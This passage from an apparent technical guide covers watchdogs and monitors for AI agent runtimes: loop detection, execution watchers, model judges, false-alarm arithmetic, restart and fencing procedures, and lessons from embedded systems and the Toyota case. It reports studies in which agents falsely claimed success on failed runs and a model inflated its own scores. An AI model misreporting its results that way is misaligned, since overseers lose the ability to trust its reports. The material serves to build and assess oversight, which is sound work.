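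Long runs are especially prone to loops because the runtime has to shorten the history to fit the model's input. When Chen and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3-8B, summarise its history, the share of runs with repeats rose from 29.0% to 57.3%. When they removed the record of the last completed call from some histories, the model repeated that call 48.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% when the record was there.

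Detecting repeated calls doesn't stop the model from proposing them. In a test of a blocker that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result instead, the model still proposed a repeated call in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as without the blocker.

### Similar steps and missing progress

Hashes miss a loop if the agent changes a single word each time. A similarity measure allows for small differences. A common one is Jaccard similarity, the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* treats an agent's reasoning as stagnant when two consecutive passages score above 75%. That threshold can also flag normal work. "Look up order 4411 and update the address" and "Look up order 4412 and update the address" share seven of nine distinct words, or 78%, although the ticket agent has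 moved on to a new order.

Other measures compare meaning. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) describes a method for agents that repeatedly revise a draft answer. It measures how much the meaning changes from one draft to the next and stops after two very small changes in a row. In one example, it stopped after four rounds instead of six. But the full method also uses a model to score each draft, and with those calls included, it cost more than any other policy in the comparison.

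As with stalls, the most direct check is whether the task has advanced. *MANTA* checks whether consecutive searches return the same set of results, and if so tells the agent to read them or answer. A progress check has to use an independent record, because an agent's report of success is unreliable. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined nearly 12,000 test runs with known outcomes. In some kinds of task, the agent claimed success in almost half of the failed runs.

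For the ticket agent, these checks would typically go wrong as follows:

| Check | Typical miss | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | Two hundred wrong addresses, all written before the limit | A long but legitimate batch of tickets |
| Same call | A search with slightly different wording each time | A delivery query every ten minutes |
| Same call and same result | A failing call whose error message includes the time | The delivery query, if the parcel hasn't moved |
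| Similar text | Two failed approaches in alternation | Several customers with the same request |
| Progress of the task | Tickets closed with the wrong answer | One hard ticket that takes an hour |

### Execution watchers

An execution watcher applies rules to the agent's actions as they happen to catch repetition and other problems. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) presents LivePlan, which records a coding agent's steps as a graph. An edge back to an earlier step indicates a repeated action, and a cycle through several steps indicates that the agent is going back and forth. LivePlan also flags an agent that stays too long in one phase of the work or skips a planned phase, such as testing. It checks each proposed step before it runs, so it can block bad actions.

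Rules detect only the problems they were written to detect. Test results for watchers also need careful reading. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) report in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* that their watcher for robot agents detected 61.3% of violations in simulation. But they had set the watcher's chance of detecting a violation at 60% on average, so the result mostly reproduces that setting and isn't evidence of how well a real watcher would perform.

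Their calculation does show why repeated checks help. If a watcher detects a violation with probability s at each check, and the violation lasts for k checks, the chance of detecting it at least once is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. With s = 0.6 and three checks, that is about 94%. The formula assumes that the checks fail independently, so it doesn't apply to a rule that lacks the relevant pattern and will miss the violation every time. Repetition also doesn't help with a violation that is over in an instant, because it gets only one check.

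Wink uses a model instead of fixed rules, so it can also detect an agent that has departed from its instructions. It reads the session at regular intervals, every five steps in one experiment, while the agent keeps working. If it finds misbehaviour, it adds corrective advice to the agent's next input. Inspecting in parallel avoids slowing the agent down, but an agent can delete a folder within five steps, and *Cadence* (2026) points out that a severe fault may become impossible to repair before the inspection finishes.

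### Monitors for a whole fleet

Some faults are too small to notice in a single run, such as replies that get slightly slower every day. *VIGIL*, the second runtime mentioned earlier that watches and repairs another, looks for them in the logs. Its first version reads up to 500 events, usually from the last 24 hours. Fixed rules label each event with a human emotion and a strength, so a long delay might count as "frustration" at 0.9. The strength halves every twelve hours, so recent events count more. VIGIL uses the pattern that builds up to propose changes to the agent's instructions and code, but it doesn't restart anything.

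VIGIL's developer first tried it on a reminder agent built for the purpose, with a log of twelve events. The agent told users at once that it had set their reminders, but confirmation from the server came 97 seconds later on average. The agent completed every task without crashing, so a heartbeat would have shown no fault. VIGIL's own diagnostic tool failed during the test because of a programming error. VIGIL reported the error and suggested a fix, which a person then had to make.

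A 2026 version of *VIGIL* monitors a fleet, meaning many agents over many sessions. In a test with 20 agents and seven episodes, it was the only one of four systems to detect kinds of failure that nobody had described to it beforehand, doing so in the fourth episode. A competing system missed gradual drift for five episodes. None of the four raised a false alarm, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the test had only 140 agent-episodes. Even if all of them had been healthy, a monitor that wrongly flags 2% of healthy episodes would have had about a 6% chance of raising no false alarm. The developer repeated the test with two more random seeds and got identical detections, so the repeats add little.

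### Can a model find the fault in the records?

A runtime's telemetry, the record of its calls with their timing and results, contains much more information than a heartbeat. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models can diagnose faults from it. They used five applications, including one that writes database queries and one that assesses job candidates, each with three to five cooperating agents. They deliberately caused ten types of fault at the points where an agent calls a tool, a model, another agent or a guardrail (a check that should block forbidden requests).

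This produced 250 faulty runs and 25 normal ones. For each run, the telemetry listed every operation with its status, duration, input and output. A typical full record was about 108,000 tokens, so the researchers also made a short version with one line per operation and a count of identical calls. Five models received these records without labels and ranked the most likely faults. The table shows how often two of the models had the right fault among their first three guesses, out of 25 runs for each fault.

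| Fault | Where | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool returns an error | Tool | 25 | 24 |
| Request to another agent times out | Between agents | 20 | 23 |
| Tool answers about 15 seconds late | Tool | 9 | 11 |
| Other agent answers about 15 seconds late | Between agents | 13 | 7 |
| Same tool call repeats at least three times | Tool | 6 | 2 |
| Call goes to the wrong tool | Tool | 5 | 3 |
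| Task goes to the wrong agent | Agent | 3 | 10 |
| Oversized response fills the model's input | Model | 1 | 0 |
| Tool's output is altered | Tool | 5 | 4 |
| Guardrail lets a forbidden request through | Guardrail | 1 | 1 |

DeepSeek-v4-pro, the strongest model, ranked the right fault first in 24.8% of the faulty runs, compared with about 9% for random guessing. It named the right component in 31% of the runs that had one to name, and got both right in 22%. A watchdog only has to detect that something is wrong, which may be easier than naming the exact fault.

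The loops are the most surprising failure, since the record showed the number of identical calls. A program that counted these calls would have found all 25 loops, because the researchers had verified that each contained at least three. It would also have raised false alarms, for example on a run with a different fault in which a framework made 1,591 identical calls just to check its message queue.

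The guardrail fault is harder to detect in principle, because the record of an approval looks the same whether the approval was right or wrong. Giving the models a normal run for comparison helped with several faults, especially oversized responses, but not with this one. To detect it, a monitor has to know the policy and check the request against it.

### What a model adds as a judge

A model is useful for judging a request against a policy, and sometimes it is clearly better than fixed patterns. In *StepShield* (2026), which tests detectors of rogue agents, a model detected 95.4% of the rogue runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the normal ones. A pattern-based detector found 86% of the rogue runs but wrongly flagged 78% of the normal ones.

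On other tasks, model judges do worse than simple classifiers. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* compared model judges with classifiers that use only word frequencies. For the same amount of human review, the classifiers found four to eight times as many false claims of success as the best judge. So an operator can't assume that a judge that detects one fault well will also detect another.

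A judge may also give different verdicts on the same input. Zhang and colleagues ran DeepSeek-v4-pro twice on the same records, using the setting that should make its answers most repeatable, and its first guess differed in 48% of cases. Its overall accuracy hardly changed, so the average score did not reveal the problem. Hou and colleagues found a smaller effect in their filter. Three runs on the same 340 candidates kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures, and three other models each kept only 41 to 54.

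Models can also score too generously, particularly when they score themselves. The 2026 *VIGIL* study found that GPT-4o inflated its own scores by 1.05 points, apparently on a five-point scale. Wink's results also depend on a judge, which classified 91% of agents as recovered after a single piece of advice. Among the verdicts that the researchers checked by hand, about one in seven of those reporting a recovery was wrong. A comparison with agents that received no advice suggests a smaller effect. Inspections found misbehaviour 15.1% of the time with advice and 18.6% without, so some of the agents that recovered would probably have done so anyway.

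### Why most alarms can be false

Most alarms from a timeout can be false, as the earlier example of stalled runs showed, and the same is true of an excellent misbehaviour detector if the fault is rare enough. Suppose 1 run in 1,000 misbehaves, and a detector flags 99% of the bad runs and 1% of the good ones. In 100,000 runs there are 100 bad ones, of which it flags 99. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 good ones. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are real, or about 9%. In general, if b is the share of bad runs, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

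bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

When b is small, the share of alarms that are real depends mainly on how f compares with b. For half of the alarms to be real in this example, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1%. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would make almost no difference.

Real detectors do worse. In *StepShield*, 8.1% of the test runs were rogue, and about 60% of the model's alarms were real. With the same error rates, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real if 1 run in 1,000 were rogue. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) did this calculation for a detector of agents that attackers have taken over, and found that only 0.4% of its alarms would be real if 1 run in 1,000 were hijacked.

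As with timeouts, false alarms add up over a long run. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) describes a monitor set to flag 5% of harmless calls. It flagged at least one call in 59% of runs, so halting every run at its first alarm would have stopped more than half of them.

In the 1-in-1,000 example, a watchdog that restarts the agent at every alarm would restart ten healthy runs for each bad one. Each restart can lose work or repeat an action, so the restarts could easily do more harm than the fault. A second check is a better response to an alarm about rare misbehaviour. If a second detector with the same error rates examined only the flagged runs, and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, about 91% of the remaining alarms would be real. Two models that read the same log would probably share many errors. *CANDID* (2026), a system for agents that operate a computer's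 screen, first applies a simple repetition rule and then questions a model, which also receives the task and a current screenshot.

Automatic action is easier to justify for loops because they are much more common. At the 5% rate that Nanda and colleagues found, about 84% of the 99% detector's alarms would be correct. But a restart may still be the wrong response to a real loop, since many of the looping runs that Chen and colleagues studied still finished their task.

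## What should happen when the watchdog fires?

The watchdog should trigger a restart if an agent has crashed or stalled, because the old copy is doing no useful work. If the agent is looping or doing the wrong thing, the watchdog should stop it first, since a restarted copy may do the same thing. In both cases, the old copy has to lose its ability to act before a new one starts.

### The restart sequence

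Suppose the watchdog concludes at 3:10 a.m. that the ticket agent has stalled. A careful restart has seven steps:

1. *Save diagnostics.* The watchdog copies the last log lines, the terminal text and the list of running commands to a place that the restart won't touch. arc42 warns that a restart without this step destroys the evidence needed to find the cause.
2. *Request shutdown.* The supervisor asks the runtime to exit, which gives it a chance to finish writing its log and close its connections.
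3. *Wait.* A stalled runtime may never respond, so the wait needs a limit. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on many machines, allows 30 seconds by default.
4. *Kill.* If the runtime is still there, the supervisor has the operating system end it by force. This has to include any programs the runtime started, since a tool can outlive the loop, as the 30-second command in Joshi's test did.
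5. *Confirm that the old copy can no longer act.* On a single machine, the supervisor can check that the processes are gone. If the old copy ran on a machine that has stopped answering, the supervisor has to block it in another way, for instance by cancelling its passwords.
6. *Start the new copy.*
7. *Check it.* The watchdog ignores missing heartbeats during a short grace period, because starting up can be slow. It then looks for evidence of work, such as a first finished step.

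The diagnostics step needs its own time limit, because a blocked disk that stalled the agent could also stall the copying.

### Two agents at once

The confirmation in step 5 matters most after a false alarm. Suppose the ticket agent runs on a rented machine that freezes for ten minutes. The heartbeats stop, the supervisor starts a new copy elsewhere, and then the old machine resumes. The old copy has received no signal that it was replaced, so it continues with the ticket it had open. Two agents are working on the same tickets, and both may refund the same customer.

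A common defence is a lease, which is permission to act that expires unless the holder renews it. The supervisor starts a new copy only after the old copy's lease has expired. Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, explains why this isn't enough. A program can check its lease, find it valid, freeze, and then send its write after the lease has expired. Checking again just before the write doesn't help, because the program can freeze between the check and the write. Network delays can cause the same fault without a freeze. Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which packets arrived about 90 seconds late.

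Fencing solves this by moving the check to the system that receives the write. Each new copy of the agent gets a higher number than the last and attaches it to every request. In Kleppmann's example, a client with number 33 freezes, and another client gets number 34 and writes to the storage service. When the first client resumes and sends its write, the service rejects the write because it has already processed a request numbered 34.

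Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, applies this to agents that write software. Whatever needs protection, such as the shared copy of the code, has to check the number itself. If the scheduler that hands out the work did the check, it would happen too early, because the scheduler may be wrong about which agents are still running.

*The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes a Google service that issues such numbers. In its example, protecting an existing file server takes only two extra statements and one extra parameter. The server can check a number against Chubby's records or against the highest number it has received. The second check leaves a gap because the server still accepts requests from the old copy until the new copy sends its first request with the higher number. So the new ticket agent should send its number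 to the order database before it reads any records.

Many outside services, such as email providers, don't check fencing numbers. An operator can put a small gateway program in front of such a service and give only the gateway the password. The gateway then refuses requests with an old number, but it can't recall an email it has already passed on. Fencing also doesn't prevent bad decisions by the current copy. As Jarmak notes, a request with the current number still has to pass the normal checks.

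### What faster recovery is worth

Availability is the share of time in which a system works. Engineers calculate it as

A = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR)

where MTTF, the mean time to failure, is how long the system runs on average before it fails, and MTTR, the mean time to repair, is how long it then takes to work again. If the ticket agent fails after every 20 hours of work and needs 20 minutes to recover, its availability is 20 / (20 + 1/3), or 98.4%. Cutting the recovery to 4 minutes raises this to 99.7%. Over a 30-day month, the downtime falls from almost 12 hours to about 2.4.

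To get the same result with 20-minute recoveries, the engineers would have to make failures five times rarer, or one every 100 hours, which is often harder. In *Improving Availability with Recursive Microreboots*, Candea, Cutler and Fox (2004) argue for shortening recovery time because all software eventually fails.

The repair time begins when the agent fails, so it includes the time before the watchdog fires. With Gas Town's settings, a stall lasts about 16.5 minutes on average before a check flags it. If the restart takes 3.5 minutes, the repair time is about 20 minutes. An instant restart would still leave about 16.5 minutes and raise availability only from 98.4% to 98.6%, so cutting the repair time to 4 minutes requires faster detection.

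The formula counts an agent as available whenever it is running, including while it writes wrong addresses into customer records.

### Crash-only software and microreboots

Some engineers would leave out the polite shutdown request in steps 2 and 3. *Crash-Only Software* (Candea and Fox, 2003) proposes programs that stop only by crashing and start only by recovering. Any program may crash, so it needs a safe recovery anyway. A clean shutdown adds code that runs inside the program that may be faulty, whereas a kill from outside uses none of the program's code. Recovery code also becomes more reliable if it runs at every start, because engineers find its bugs sooner.

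Crashing a system and restarting it can even be faster than a clean reboot. In what Candea and Fox call a casual comparison, a Linux system took 104 seconds to shut down cleanly and restart, but 75 seconds to restart after a crash. Windows XP took 61 and 48 seconds, respectively. Neither method lost important data.

A crash-only agent has to keep everything important outside its runtime, for instance in a log that it updates before each tool call. If the runtime holds recent results only in memory, a kill destroys them, so it is worth requesting a clean shutdown first and allowing time for the results to be saved.

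Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues, in *Microreboot* (2004), applied the idea to the parts of a program. They rebuilt an auction website so that functions such as searching or bidding were separate components, with all important data stored elsewhere. Each component could then restart while the rest of the site kept working. They measured recovery times with 500 simulated customers on the site:

| What restarts | Average recovery time |
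|---|---|
| One component | 0.4 to 0.6 seconds |
| Group of five linked components | 0.8 seconds |
| Whole auction application | 7.7 seconds |
| Server process | 19.1 seconds |

In one experiment, researchers caused three faults, ten minutes apart. When the whole server process restarted after each fault, 11,752 customer requests failed, compared with 233 when only the affected components restarted, a 98% reduction. Fewer requests failed partly because restarting components was faster, but also because a process restart took the whole site down and lost customers' sessions.

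The recovery program tried the smallest restart first, that of a component. As long as the fault remained, it went on to restart the web front end, the whole application, the server process and the operating system, in that order, and then called a person. It also called a person if the same failure kept returning. A component restart that didn't fix the fault delayed recovery by only about half a second.

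False alarms also do less harm when restarts are less disruptive. A process restart caused 3,917 failed requests on average, while a component restart caused 78. A watchdog could therefore trigger 49 needless component restarts before the one that was needed and still cause no more failed requests than a single process restart. Slow detection also mattered less with component restarts, because the monitor could take up to 53 seconds to detect a fault and fewer requests would still fail than with an immediate process restart.

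An agent's supervisor can use the same order. It could first kill a hung tool and return an error message to the loop, then restart the runtime, and then the machine. Agents can probably tolerate fewer false alarms than the auction site, which handled short, independent requests that customers could repeat, whereas an agent's next step may depend on hours of earlier work. A needless restart can set an agent back by far more than half a second, depending on how much of its state the new copy recovers.

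The experiments also show that a restart may leave wrong data behind. Of 26 kinds of injected fault, 19 needed at most a restart of components or the web front end. Four of these 19 faults produced plausible but wrong data, for instance by swapping two users' IDs. The site worked again after the restart, but someone might still have to correct the database by hand, and restarting the whole server process didn't avoid this.

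### When the fault comes back

A restart clears temporary conditions, such as leaked memory or a broken connection. If the cause is permanent, the restarted agent fails in the same way.

In 1997, the computer on NASA's Mars Pathfinder lander kept resetting over several days because of a bug in its program that a reset couldn't fix. A low-priority task that handled weather data sometimes held a lock that an urgent task needed. Medium-priority tasks then kept the weather task from running and releasing the lock. Another part of the software detected that the urgent task had missed its deadline and reset the computer, which cancelled the rest of the day's planned activities. Engineers reproduced the fault on a copy of the lander on Earth, where they had recorded detailed traces, and sent up a change that temporarily raised the priority of any task holding the lock.

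The resets kept the lander in contact with Earth, which gave the engineers time to find the bug. But the resets might have continued for the rest of the mission if nobody had investigated. A supervisor therefore needs a rule for handling repeated restarts.

Erlang, a programming language developed for telephone exchanges, has a limit called restart intensity. If a program needs more than a set number of restarts within a set period, its supervisor stops all the programs it manages and then itself, and the supervisor above it handles the problem. For watchdogs, arc42 gives the example of three attempts within five minutes, followed by an alert.

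Kubernetes checks a program with a liveness probe, a small test that the program has to pass, and by default restarts it after three failures in a row. If the program keeps crashing, Kubernetes uses backoff, doubling the delay before each restart from ten seconds up to a maximum of five minutes. *Wactorz* also uses backoff, with a maximum delay of an hour. Both systems keep trying to restart the program indefinitely.

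Whether a supervisor should give up or keep retrying depends on the kind of fault. Suppose the model service fails at 1 a.m. for one hour, and the staff arrive at 8. A supervisor that gives up after three quick failures leaves the ticket agent down for seven hours. One that waits ten seconds before its first retry and doubles the delay each time would succeed at about 2:25. Until the delay reaches its maximum, the agent is never down for much more than twice the length of the outage.

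Suppose the agent's password expired at 1 a.m., which no restart can fix. With a maximum delay of an hour between attempts, the supervisor restarts the agent about 14 times by 8 a.m., or about 87 times if the maximum is five minutes. These restarts may do little harm, but each one could cost money or repeat an interrupted action. A supervisor limited to three restarts stops after the third and can alert someone straight away.

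An operator can combine the two by sending an alert after the third failure while slow retries continue. Stopping is probably safer for an agent that can issue refunds. Some causes of failure are easy to recognise as permanent. For example, *Wactorz* doesn't restart an agent whose code fails to compile, and reports the problem to the user.

Both kinds of rule can miss a slow crash cycle. An agent that crashes every eleven minutes never reaches three failures in five minutes. Kubernetes also resets its delay once a program has run for ten minutes without a problem, so the agent would restart about 130 times a day with hardly any delay. A separate daily count of restarts would reveal this.

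Another response to repeated errors, used in *Wactorz*, is to have a language model rewrite the agent's code. In its demonstration, a user asked for an agent that counts people on a camera and divides by zero once the count reaches ten. The division raised three errors in four seconds. The model then removed it, and the agent continued counting from ten but no longer did what the user had asked. The developers acknowledge this and note that an operator has to judge whether repaired code still does its job. They showed a single run and haven't measured how often such repairs succeed.

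### Restart storms

Restarts can also harm a service that many agents share. Suppose a model service can answer 100 calls a second and its agents make 80. A brief fault halves its capacity, calls begin to time out, and each runtime tries a failed call up to three times. Demand can now reach 240 calls a second. Even after the fault ends and capacity returns to 100, the service stays overloaded because calls keep timing out and being retried.

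Researchers call it a metastable failure when a temporary event pushes a system into a bad state and a feedback loop keeps it there. Adding some capacity may not be enough to end the failure, so operators often have to cut the load sharply until the queues clear.

Watchdogs can make an overload worse if they restart agents that are only waiting for the service to respond, because each restarted agent may send its saved history to the model again.

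Jarmak recommends several ways to keep this traffic down:

- A *retry budget* limits retries to a share of all calls. With a budget of 10%, the 80 calls a second could grow only to 88, which the service can handle. A limit of three tries per call doesn't have this effect when many calls fail at once.
- *Jitter* adds a random amount to each delay. Without it, 200 agents that failed together and follow the same backoff rule would all return at the same moments.
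- *Admission limits* control how many agents may recover at once, so that some capacity remains for agents that are still working.

This advice comes mostly from engineers' experience with large online services. Jarmak gives no general figure for how much capacity to reserve, and instead proposes that operators cause an outage on purpose and compare limited with unlimited recovery.

Candea and colleagues ran the auction site on two machines under double the usual load and sent one machine's customers to the other while the first recovered. With a process restart, 3,227 requests took longer than eight seconds, compared with three with a component restart. On eight machines, the numbers were nine and zero, because the remaining machines could share the extra load.

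If half of all agents stall within the same minute, the stalls probably have a common cause, such as a problem with the model service. Restarting the agents won't fix it, so the supervisor should hold back the restarts and alert someone.

### Other responses

A watchdog has four main alternatives to a restart. It can pause the agent, which keeps the runtime in memory but prevents further steps. It can reduce the agent's permissions so that the agent can continue only with harmless work. It can also put the agent in the safe state described earlier or escalate to a person.

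| Response | Stall | Loop | Wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | Usually the best response | May repeat the loop if the new copy has the same history | Doesn't undo the action and may lead to more |
| Pause | Preserves evidence but restores no work | Stops the cost while a second check runs | Prevents further damage |
| Reduced permissions | No help | Limits the damage but not the cost | Useful if only one kind of action is affected |
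| Safe state | After restarts have failed | After a correction has failed | Best for actions that are hard to reverse |
| Escalation | When restarts reach their limit | If the loop returns | Needed in nearly every case |

When an agent loops, the least disruptive response is often to warn it that it is repeating itself and let it continue, since many looping runs finish anyway. Pausing the agent makes sense if the loop costs a lot of money or sends messages to customers. If a second check confirms the loop, the supervisor can restart the agent, but it should also change something, such as by removing the repeated steps from the agent's history.

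Pausing an agent can cause the same problem as the frozen machine in the earlier example. If the agent's lease expires while it is paused and the supervisor gives its tickets to another copy, resuming it leaves two agents working on the same tickets. The supervisor should therefore check the fencing number before it lets a paused agent continue.

After a wrong action, reducing the agent's permissions can keep part of the service running. If the ticket agent has written wrong addresses, the runtime could block all changes to customer records while the agent continues drafting replies for staff to review. This only works if the agent can't control the block and the watchdog can identify which kind of action went wrong. Jarmak sorts actions in a similar way in her system, where agents may restart services freely but need confirmation each time they delete a code branch. An operator could use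 such a list to decide which permissions the watchdog withdraws first.

If the agent is deleting folders, the watchdog should stop everything immediately. But if the agent has issued a refund and not yet recorded it when it is stopped, the next person to open the ticket may issue it again. The alert should therefore include the last action, the saved diagnostics and the number of restarts so far.

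Escalation also has to work when nobody is available to answer. In *Wactorz*, an agent can ask the operator a question and wait. The question stays in an inbox, even across restarts, until someone replies. The ticket agent should remain in its safe state until it gets a reply. If a person stopped the agent on purpose, the watchdog must not restart it.

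## What if the watchdog itself fails?

A watchdog usually fails without any sign. The agent keeps working and nobody receives an alarm, just as when everything is fine. Staff find out when the agent next stalls and nothing restarts it.

How long a dead watchdog goes unnoticed depends on how often the agent fails. If the ticket agent fails every 20 hours, as in the earlier example, staff will notice within about a day. If it fails only twice a year, the watchdog may be dead for months before anyone notices. Regular tests shorten this time. Suppose a watchdog dies once a year on average, and staff pause the agent on purpose every 30 days to see whether the watchdog reacts. They find a dead watchdog after 15 days on average, so the agent has no working watchdog for about 4% of the year. A daily test would reduce this to about 0.14%.

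### Other ways to fail

A watchdog can also be running and still be useless, for three main reasons:

- *It depends on the same things as the agent.* arc42 calls this "shared-fate deployment". A shared clock, network or password can be as harmful as a shared machine. If both take the time from one clock and it stops, the countdown stops too. If the watchdog restarts the agent through the agent's own account, an expired password stops the agent and also prevents the restart.
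- *The wrong code resets it*, as with heartbeats from a background thread.
- *Someone has switched it off.* An engineer may disable the watchdog before an update, so that it doesn't react to the planned stop, and then forget to enable it again. A disable command that expires after an hour avoids this.

Every guarantee a watchdog offers also assumes that the agent can't alter the watchdog.

### Stricter timers

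Engineers who build controllers for factories and cars have worked on the first two problems for decades. Many processors have a watchdog on the same chip, but a defect in the chip can disable both. *Improving Industrial Functional Safety Compliance with High Performance Supervisory Circuits*, an article from Analog Devices, a chipmaker that sells watchdog timers, recommends putting the watchdog on a second chip with its own clock. A separate power supply gives similar protection against a drop in voltage.

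A windowed watchdog rejects resets that come too early as well as too late. A program that skips half its work may reset the watchdog too soon, which a simple timer would accept as normal. In an agent, a window could also detect one kind of endless loop. Suppose the ticket agent's steps normally take between 20 seconds and ten minutes, and the model service starts to refuse every call. The loop may then complete a failed step every tenth of a second. A windowed watchdog would fire at the first of these steps, which a simple timer would count as progress. However, the window also adds a new kind of false alarm, when a legitimate step is very short.

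Logical monitoring checks whether the parts of a program ran in the right order. Each routine leaves a marker when it runs, and the program resets the watchdog only if the list of markers is complete and correct. Nobody can write the expected list for an agent's actions in advance, because the agent chooses them as it goes. But the runtime around the agent follows a fixed order: it receives the model's reply, checks permission, records the call, starts the tool and saves the result. If a tool starts without a marker from the permission check, the runtime has a serious fault, even if the step took a normal amount of time.

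A question-and-answer watchdog requires the program to calculate something each time it resets the timer. The watchdog in one Analog Devices chip holds an eight-bit number. The processor reads it, shifts the bits by one place, fills the gap with a bit calculated from the others, and returns the result within the time window. The number takes every value from 1 to 255 before repeating, so a stuck routine that keeps sending its last answer fails at the next question. In an agent, the loop itself has to produce the answer rather than a background thread.

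AUTOSAR, a partnership that sets standards for car software, combines several of these checks in a program called the Watchdog Manager. It collects markers from each monitored part of the software and checks how often the part runs, how long it takes between markers, and whether the markers come in a valid order. If a check fails, the manager can stop resetting a hardware timer, which then restarts the computer. The timer also restarts the computer if the manager itself stops running, because nothing resets it.

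AUTOSAR also describes the gaps in this scheme. The manager checks the time between two markers only when the second one arrives, so it detects a slow step but misses one that never ends. If a part has only one marker, at its start, the manager can tell only that the part has started again. More markers would reveal more faults but make the configuration large and complex.

### What the coverage classes mean

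Two safety standards, IEC 61508 for industrial equipment and ISO 26262 for cars, rate such checks by diagnostic coverage. This is the share of a part's dangerous failures that the check detects:

DC = rate of detected dangerous failures / rate of all dangerous failures

Both standards use three classes: low (60%), medium (90%) and high (99%). Analog Devices lists the IEC classes, and Microchip's *Safety Mechanisms Grouped by Technique References* lists those of ISO 26262. The two lists give simple and windowed timers the same ratings. In the table, the rating for logical monitoring alone comes from the ISO list, and the rating for the combination comes from the IEC list.

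| Check | Typical miss | Class | Highest claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple timer with its own clock | Program skips work but resets the timer | Low | 60% |
| Windowed timer with its own clock | Right duration, wrong order | Medium | 90% |
| Logical monitoring | Right order, wrong speed | Medium | 90% |
| Timing and logical monitoring combined | Right order and speed, wrong result | High | 99% |

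If a large number of controllers have 1,000 dangerous failures a year in the part being checked, a simple timer leaves at least 400 of them undetected, a windowed timer at least 100, and the combination at least 10. Detecting 99% of failures instead of 90% reduces the number left undetected by nine-tenths.

These percentages are the most that a manufacturer may claim for a type of check, and a poor implementation can do much worse. Analog Devices notes that for designs the standard doesn't cover, engineers can validate a claim only by inserting faults and counting how many the check detects. The figures also concern hardware failures in processors that run fixed programs. If an agent writes wrong addresses into customer records on a working computer, that isn't a hardware failure, so a watchdog with "high" coverage could miss every such error.

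### The Toyota case

In 2013, an Oklahoma jury heard a lawsuit that partly concerned the design of a watchdog. A 2005 Toyota Camry had crashed into an embankment, severely injuring the driver, Jean Bookout, and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. The plaintiffs blamed the software that controlled the throttle, which regulates engine power.

*2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, Barr's slides for his testimony as the plaintiffs' expert, describes software with 24 tasks, small programs that should all keep running. Barr argued that corrupted memory could kill one task while the others continued, and that the watchdog could never detect the death of most tasks because it was reset by a timer interrupt. The processor runs this interrupt at fixed intervals whatever state the tasks are in, so the resets had the same weakness as a heartbeat from a background thread.

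Barr listed what happened when each task died, based on vehicle tests and his reading of the code. For 15 of the 24 tasks, no safety mechanism reacted in at least one test. The watchdog restarted the computer for only one task. For the other eight, the engine stalled or lost power, but for four of them this happened only after the driver changed the pressure on a pedal.

The most important task, which Barr called Task X, calculated how far to open the throttle. It also contained all five of the software's fail-safe modes, so they stopped working when it died. A separate monitor chip could detect this, but only when the brake switched on or off. In one test, the brake was already lightly on when Task X died, and no fail-safe acted for more than 30 seconds. Barr concluded that Task X had more likely than not died undetected in the Bookout crash. He said he couldn't identify the specific defect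 with certainty, because restarting the car erased the evidence.

The jury awarded $3 million, and the parties settled before jurors could decide on punitive damages. Toyota told Insurance Journal (2013) that it strongly disagreed with the verdict. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Toyota settles acceleration lawsuit after $3-million verdict* (2013), the company denied any safety defect and argued that many such incidents happened because drivers stepped on the gas instead of the brake.

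The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, rejected Barr's theory in its *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2015). It objected that he had named no specific defect and had never reproduced a task death in real driving. He had only caused task deaths artificially, and these neither opened the throttle suddenly nor caused any loss of braking. Pressing the brake cut the throttle's power. NHTSA argued that if the driver's foot was already on the brake, the engine would be stuck at idle, which would pose little danger. It also found no sign of the expected symptoms in complaints or warranty records.

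Barr had pointed out that 24 tasks allow more than 16 million combinations of dead and living tasks, too many to test. NHTSA replied that this put the theory beyond scientific evaluation. An earlier joint study with NASA had also found no electronic cause, and the U.S. Department of Transportation quoted a NASA engineer as saying there was "no evidence that a malfunction in electronics caused large unintended accelerations". According to the Federal Register's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2016), even the plaintiffs' lawyers conceded in a related settlement that their experts had found no defect that explained the wide range of reported incidents.

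Safety Research & Strategies' *NHTSA Denies Toyota Unintended Acceleration Defect Petition* criticized the agency because its investigators hadn't examined the Camry's software line by line, as Barr had. It also reported Barr's complaint that they never contacted him. The petition NHTSA denied in 2015 also concerned Corollas, whose throttle software came from a different supplier than the Camry's. When NHTSA denied another petition in 2016, it stated that the denial wasn't a finding that no defect exists.

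The two accounts partly concern different events. Barr counts any acceleration the driver didn't intend, including a throttle that stays open. NHTSA was mainly explaining cars that surge from a standstill or low speed while the brakes seem to fail, and its definition excludes a stuck throttle. NHTSA argues strongly that task death doesn't explain those surges. Its case is weaker on the danger of a throttle stuck at higher speed, because in a test shown in Barr's slides, a car with a set speed of 68 miles an hour passed 90 after a task death.

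NHTSA disputes whether tasks die in real driving and what the car does if they do, but not that a timer interrupt reset the watchdog. That design is a weakness whether or not it contributed to the crash, because a watchdog should be reset only after every important task has shown that it is running.

### Watchers that fail together

A second watchdog can catch faults that the first one misses. The two can run on separate machines, where both monitor the agent and send each other heartbeats, so that if one dies, the other raises an alarm. Only one of them should be able to restart the agent. If the connection between them breaks, each will stop receiving heartbeats, just as if the other had died, and if both could then restart the agent, two copies of it could end up running.

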